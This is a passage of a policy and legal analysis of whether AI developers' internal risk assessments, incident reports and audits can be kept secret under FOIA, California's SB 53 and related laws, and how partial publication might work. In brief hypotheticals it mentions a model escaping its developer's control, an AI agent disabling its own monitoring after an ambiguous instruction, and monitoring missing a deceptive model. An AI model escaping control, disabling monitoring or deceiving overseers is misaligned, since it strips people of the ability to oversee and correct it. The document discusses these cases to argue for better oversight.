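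The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement but left in place the power Biden had relied on. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the President can still demand information about commercial capabilities that affect national security. In his June 2026 order, President Trump instead asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. Some developers may prefer that, but section 705(d) protects only information the government obtains under section 705, so voluntary reports do not automatically get its protection.

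It is also uncertain whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The only part of the Defense Production Act on the Department of Justice's list of qualifying statutes concerns foreign investments. A requester could argue that section 705(d) leaves too much to the President, who may release the information, and to the submitter, who decides what to mark as confidential. But courts have accepted other statutes with similar features. The Department's list includes a tariff law that protects information the submitter designates as proprietary, and export-control laws that protect licence applications even though the Commerce Secretary may release them in the national interest.

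Section 705(d) would therefore probably qualify. If it didn't, it could still help an agency that relied on Exemption 4, because an agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm when a law prohibits disclosure. But the agency would still have to prove that the information was commercial, so it might again have to release the safety team's warning.

### Research agreements and the agency's own tests

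A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory and a private partner share staff, equipment and information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the government's main AI testing centre, used these agreements for the AI safety consortium it created in 2024.

The rule for these agreements uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential commercial information. A developer's unpublished training method would easily qualify, and the agency would have to withhold it. The agreement would add no protection for information that Exemption 4 does not cover, such as an opinion with no clear link to trade.

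These agreements are more useful for the results of government tests, which are difficult to protect under Exemption 4. If the tests are part of the joint research, the agency can choose to protect the results for up to five years, provided they would have been confidential commercial information had they come from the company. Before handing over a model, a developer could ask the agency to promise this protection in the agreement. However, a contract cannot make a statute meant for joint research cover ordinary regulatory reports.

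### California's confidential summaries

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) created the most directly relevant protection. Its reporting rule for internal use covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model escaping its developer's control.

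Section 22757.13(f) exempts reports of these assessments from the California Public Records Act, along with reports of critical safety incidents and disclosures by employees who work on such risks. Nobody has to prove that the information is commercial or that its release would harm the company. The Office must also limit access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know".

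SB 53 exempts the developer's reports more clearly than any of the five federal laws, but it requires less information than the proposals for internal research reports would. It does not require developers to report research budgets or the share of work that AI systems perform, and it does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer can choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months, and must send a summary only if it has an assessment to summarise. But the developer must also publish how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, so it could not easily avoid sending summaries by making no assessments.

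An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this information public. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators removed assessments of risks from internal use of models from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the state instead. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee lists both changes among those made to address opponents' concerns.

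Although incident reports are confidential from the public, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send them, along with employees' disclosures, to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The clause allowing this sharing does not mention the summaries of internal-use assessments. That omission, together with the "need to know" rule, suggests that legislators wanted tighter limits on the summaries.

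If California forwards an incident report to a federal agency, the state's exemption does not control how the agency answers a FOIA request for it. Exemption 3 requires a federal statute, so the agency would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. A developer would therefore benefit if California got a written promise of confidentiality from the agency before forwarding the report.

Unlike the 2022 federal law, SB 53 also does not bar the use of reports as evidence. The state may use a developer's report to enforce SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million. These rules should discourage outright deception, but a developer may still prefer a short, cautious summary to a detailed one that a plaintiff could later obtain.

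### New York and Congress

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Starting in January 2027, it will require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Whether each kind of report has its own exemption matters to developers because New York's general records law is less protective than Exemption 4. Apart from trade secrets, that law protects companies' submissions only if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to their competitive position. An embarrassing incident report could easily fail that test, which closely resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected for FOIA in 2019.

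Federal legislation could change where these reports go. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. Developers may then comply with those rules instead, even if the rules don't require a report to California. A developer that switched would have whatever protection the federal rules provided instead of California's clear exemption.

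Bills before Congress also need checking for a citation to Exemption 3. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require advanced AI developers to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. If Congress passed a bill like this without the citation, the most valuable technical material would probably still be protected as trade secrets, but a developer's explanations of what went wrong in a test might not be.

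The bills to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act would not fill this gap. Peters's original bill would extend the act unchanged, and the act's definitions do not cover most of an internal research report. Congress would need to name these reports in a statute and decide separately whether regulators and plaintiffs may use them.

### Records that never reach an agency

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

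Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the board committee oversees the auditors' findings and the company's response. An audit report could therefore go from the auditor to the board without any federal agency obtaining it.

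*Forsham v. Harris* (1980) explains why FOIA would not reach such a report. Private doctors and scientists had used about $15 million in federal grants to study diabetes treatments. They concluded that some drugs increased the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration relied on their findings. Other doctors disputed the study and asked the government for the raw data. The grant terms entitled the government to obtain the data, but it had never done so.

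The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records despite federal funding, supervision and a right of access, and that FOIA did not oblige the government to use that right. Justice Brennan dissented because the public could not examine the evidence behind a government decision. In 1998 Congress partly adopted his view by directing that certain data from federally funded research be available through FOIA. That change applies to research grants, so it would not cover an audit that a company pays for itself.

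A government promise not to keep a copy is less reliable if the agency effectively runs the audit. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit treated survey data held by a contractor as agency records because the Department had ordered the research and controlled the data. By contrast, in *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), the same court held that records of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies the agency controlled, were not agency records because nobody at the agency had used them. An auditor that a developer hires, pays and instructs looks much more like the private researchers in *Forsham* than the contractor in *Burka*.

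Officials might read the auditor's report at the company's office without taking a copy. The report would then probably stay outside FOIA. But any notes they made for the agency's use would probably be agency records, and Exemption 4 might not cover the officials' own conclusions.

A report in private custody also lacks the protection of the Trade Secrets Act, which binds federal employees but not an auditor working only for the company. The company must therefore rely mainly on its contract and private trade-secret law. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can still demand the report from the company or the auditor.

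The quality of these audits is also uncertain. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance services, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose a narrow audit that leaves out its most serious risks. If officials never see the report, they may not know what the auditor left out, and they cannot act on a warning that only the board receives.

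## What does the public lose when such reports are secret, and can the loss be reduced?

When an agency keeps a company's report secret, outsiders cannot learn the facts in it or check whether the agency acted on them. Critics of *Argus Leader* worry most about losing that check on the government.

### The critics' case

*Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA* (Varadarajan, 2021) places the Supreme Court's ruling in a longer history of companies keeping more and more secret. Early American trade secret cases concerned technical information such as formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies now claim secrecy for source code, prices and even staff diversity statistics. For more than 40 years, judges in FOIA cases resisted this trend with a narrow definition of a trade secret and the competitive harm test. That test counted harm from competitors using the information, but not damage to a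 company's reputation. In Varadarajan's view, the Supreme Court "toppled" these limits.

She argues that Exemption 4 may now cover more than private trade secret law. Most private cases involve departing employees, and she thinks this restrains the broadest secrecy claims. One likely reason is that a former employee knows the information and can dispute that it was ever secret, while a FOIA requester has never seen it.

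Varadarajan is especially concerned about companies that do the government's work, such as suppliers of voting machines, breathalyser tests and software that assesses bail. Secrecy about these products hides how the government treats people. The argument applies less directly to an AI developer's account of its own research. But a regulator's response to that account is government conduct, and the public can't judge it without knowing roughly what the regulator learned.

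In her 2024 essay, *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep valuable information from competitors. She finds some hope in the rulings on execution drugs and the muscular dystrophy drug, because they require courts to look harder at whether information is commercial and whether its release would cause harm. She also cites a 2021 New York ruling that consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial information. Her optimism needs some qualification, since the requesters in both drug cases eventually lost.

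In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argue that the FDA can and should disclose confidential data on prescription drugs and vaccines. The case is particularly strong for drug trials, because outside statisticians can reanalyse the results and doctors can change what they prescribe. Outsiders could do less with a safety team's opinion of an AI model they have never used, but they could do a good deal with comparable figures from several developers.

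Injury records from Amazon's warehouses show how useful such comparisons can be. The Center for Investigative Reporting asked the Department of Labor for records that Amazon had submitted, and in 2020 a California court ruled for the Center. The Department later published injury records from many employers. In 2021 *The Washington Post* used them to calculate that Amazon's warehouses had reported serious injuries at nearly twice the rate of other companies' warehouses in 2020. This calculation required competitors' records as well as Amazon's. The regulator had both, but workers and journalists could not make the comparison until the records were public.

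### How often agencies cite Exemption 4

Government figures show no lasting increase in how often agencies cite Exemption 4 since *Argus Leader*. One might expect an increase if the ruling had led agencies to withhold much more business information. The table draws on the Department of Justice's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2018*, its *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2022*, and its summary for 2025. Fiscal year 2018 was the last full year before the ruling.

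| Fiscal year | Exemption 4 as a share of all exemptions cited | Homeland Security's share of all requests received |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.29% | 46% |
| 2022 | 1.17% | 58% |
| 2025 | 0.68% | 60% |

The number of times agencies cited Exemption 4 also fell slightly at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Information Act Requests in FY2020* (2021) counts 13,234 uses in fiscal 2019, which ended three months after the ruling, and 12,650 in fiscal 2020. But agencies processed fewer requests during the pandemic, and the rate rose slightly, from about 15 citations per 1,000 processed requests in fiscal 2019 to about 16 in fiscal 2020.

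These figures do not prove that the ruling had no effect. Requests to the Department of Homeland Security, many of them to its immigration service, have grown much faster than requests to other agencies. Immigration files seldom contain business secrets, so this growth lowers Exemption 4's share of citations even if other agencies use it as much as before. The growth probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because other agencies' share of requests fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2025, while Exemption 4's share of citations fell by almost half.

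The counts also give one deleted price the same weight as a safety report withheld in full. They leave out requests that people never made because they expected a refusal, and they cannot show what an agency would have released under the old test. Agencies report these numbers themselves, and one looks like a copying error. The 2020 figures for two law-enforcement exemptions are identical, although one of them had been about a tenth as large the year before.

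Agencies fully granted 38% of the requests they decided on their substance in 2018, but only 19% in 2025. They cite Exemption 4 too rarely for it to explain much of that decline.

Court rulings are better evidence of the decision's effect. Blutstein, in *FOIA News*, relayed an assessment by the lawyers Kevin Barnett and Nooree Lee a year after the decision. They found that courts were protecting more information than before, although agencies had to prove confidentiality with much the same evidence as under the old test. The Congressional Research Service also expects the public to see less business information, but suggests that some companies may become more willing to supply it to the government. The annual counts cannot test that either, because they do not measure what companies supply.

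Delay may matter as much as the exemption. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request in fiscal 2025, and many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. At that speed, a developer would have filed its next quarterly report before a requester received the previous one. Because AI research changes so quickly, what an agency publishes without being asked may matter more than what FOIA can force it to release.

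### Rivals, thieves and attackers

Companies have good reason to expect commercial requests. Margaret Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) describes a law that journalists largely designed for their own use but that profit-seeking requesters now dominate. Varadarajan, summarising the research, says these requesters have "crowded out" the journalists. FOIA generally gives a company's rival the same right to records as a newspaper.

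Kwoka's research supports some protection, but not necessarily a broad exemption. Profit-seeking requesters may be investors or law firms rather than the company's competitors. If commercial requests slow down everyone else's, a wider exemption does little to help, because staff still have to review every record before withholding it. Publishing the records that businesses request most often would save staff more work.

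Agencies and companies can also reply that secrecy may serve the public better than disclosure. A regulator that learns of a weakness early can press the developer to fix it, and may learn of it only because the developer trusts the regulator to keep it private. This is convincing for details that would help an attacker. If a developer's report of an unrepaired flaw in the safeguards that stop its model from helping with cyberattacks were published, criminals could use it at once, while most of the public could do nothing with it. Similarly, a foreign government that wanted to steal a company's model weights could use details of how they are stored.

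The argument for secrecy is much less convincing for the number of incidents a developer has had, or for the fact that a safeguard failed and the company has since replaced it. This information wouldn't tell an attacker much, but it could help customers decide which model to trust with their own systems.

### When only the regulator knows

A private report protects the public only if the regulator understands it and acts on it. The recent history of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government, gives some reason for doubt. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and used to publish some of its findings. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

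On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its reports. His office later refused to release any of the 30 records that Protect Democracy had requested. Five months after the Journal's report, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the reasons for the halt are less well documented than the halt itself.

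A Republican senator protested against the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser that June. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted that the centre's published research had identified serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd accepted that adversaries might steal technology or attack US systems, and agreed that the National Security Agency should have a role in testing. But he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

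Exemption 4 does not easily explain this loss. It offers little protection to the results of the government's own tests, and the centre could publish its findings on DeepSeek's models without revealing anything an American company had submitted. Officials stopped publishing the reports, so anyone who wants new results must now request them and may face other exemptions, including the one for classified information.

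The centre also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the director hired in April partly because it disliked Anthropic, where he had worked.

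Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down its findings to please the industry. If the findings are secret, outsiders will have trouble telling which is happening.

A small staff could miss a danger even without political pressure. Suppose three developers each report that an AI agent disabled its monitoring after an ambiguous instruction. Each company treats the event as an isolated mistake, and a different official reads each report, so nobody notices the pattern. An outside researcher might notice it from a public list of incidents alone, much as reporters compared Amazon's injury rate with those of other warehouses.

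### Publishing part of a report

An agency could keep a report's sensitive details private and still give the public useful information. It could do this in several ways, each of which would affect developers' candour differently.

California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has learned about. According to CalMatters, the summary may give a clearer picture of how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but it will not identify the models involved. Legislators and the governor will see more, although the state may also remove what companies call trade secrets from their copies.

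This design should discourage candour very little, because a developer that reports ten incidents will not look worse to the public than one that reports two. It also provides information that is hard to get elsewhere. A Stanford group studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters.

For the same reason, the summary does little to hold a particular company to account. A customer cannot use an anonymous total to choose a safer developer, and a rise in the total could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Anonymity may also fail, because the law covers so few developers that readers could match an incident to a company from the date or a news story. The state can prevent this by removing more detail, but that makes the summary less useful.

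A regulator could go further than the high-level public summaries that Charnock and colleagues propose and require every developer to publish, under its own name, the same few figures, such as the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviewed. A confidential annex would explain how the company calculated each figure and what the figure leaves out.

The regulator could check the public summary against the private annex, which would discourage false claims but might also make the annex less frank. If a company publicly reports that humans review 95% of changes, its lawyers will not want it to admit in the annex that most of those reviews take a few seconds. The regulator could reduce this problem by writing the definitions itself and asking about review quality separately, so that staff can answer honestly without contradicting the published number.

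Expiry dates on confidentiality would let outsiders judge the regulator later. Suppose a safety team warns in 2027 that its monitoring might miss a deceptive model, and the agency must publish the warning in 2030. Readers could then compare what officials knew with what they did, and officials would know that any warning they ignored would eventually become public. This would require a firm commitment to release the report on a set date, because the expiry of a company's confidentiality markings under Executive Order 12600 doesn't oblige an agency to publish anything.

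The right delay depends on the information. A computing budget may be of little use to rivals after two or three years, while a training method may still be in use and a weakness in a safeguard remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Choosing a delay for frank opinions is harder, because a safety researcher may expect to be working in the same small industry when the report comes out, and may write more cautiously even if publication is years away. Removing staff names would help somewhat. An expiry date adds less to the company's legal risk than it may seem, because plaintiffs can seek a report through discovery whether or not the secrecy expires.

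Independent specialists could examine reports without waiting years. An agency might check their competence and their ties to competitors, then let a few of them read the reports in a secure room. They could compare developers, tell the agency what its staff had missed, and publish general conclusions. This would address the regulator's lack of expertise. It would also let someone outside the government say publicly that officials had ignored a serious problem, provided the agency could remove only protected details from what the specialists write and not suppress their conclusions.

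Companies would probably accept a few known readers more easily than publication, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and an AI researcher may later work for a rival. FOIA cannot provide such selective access, so the agency would need a separate arrangement with binding confidentiality terms. The agency would also need either the developer's consent or legal authority to share anything that the Trade Secrets Act protects.

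The public gets the most reliable access when the agency announces, before developers file anything, which items it will publish. Companies then have little basis for claiming that those items are confidential, so access does not depend on a long lawsuit or on an official later changing their mind. The court in the Amazon case relied largely on such a notice from the Department of Labor. Varadarajan similarly suggests that government contracts could state explicitly what contractors must disclose.

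Advance notice of which items will be published can also protect candour, if the agency promises just as clearly to keep the rest private. An engineer who knows that only the number and dates of incidents will become public has less reason to soften the description of what went wrong. The approach suits facts that a company cannot easily make look better. It works best when reporting is compulsory, because a developer that volunteers information can stop sending it after receiving the notice. Even if only a count is published, a company may be tempted to decide that a borderline event was not an incident, so the agency would need a precise definition of an incident and the power to inspect the logs behind the number.
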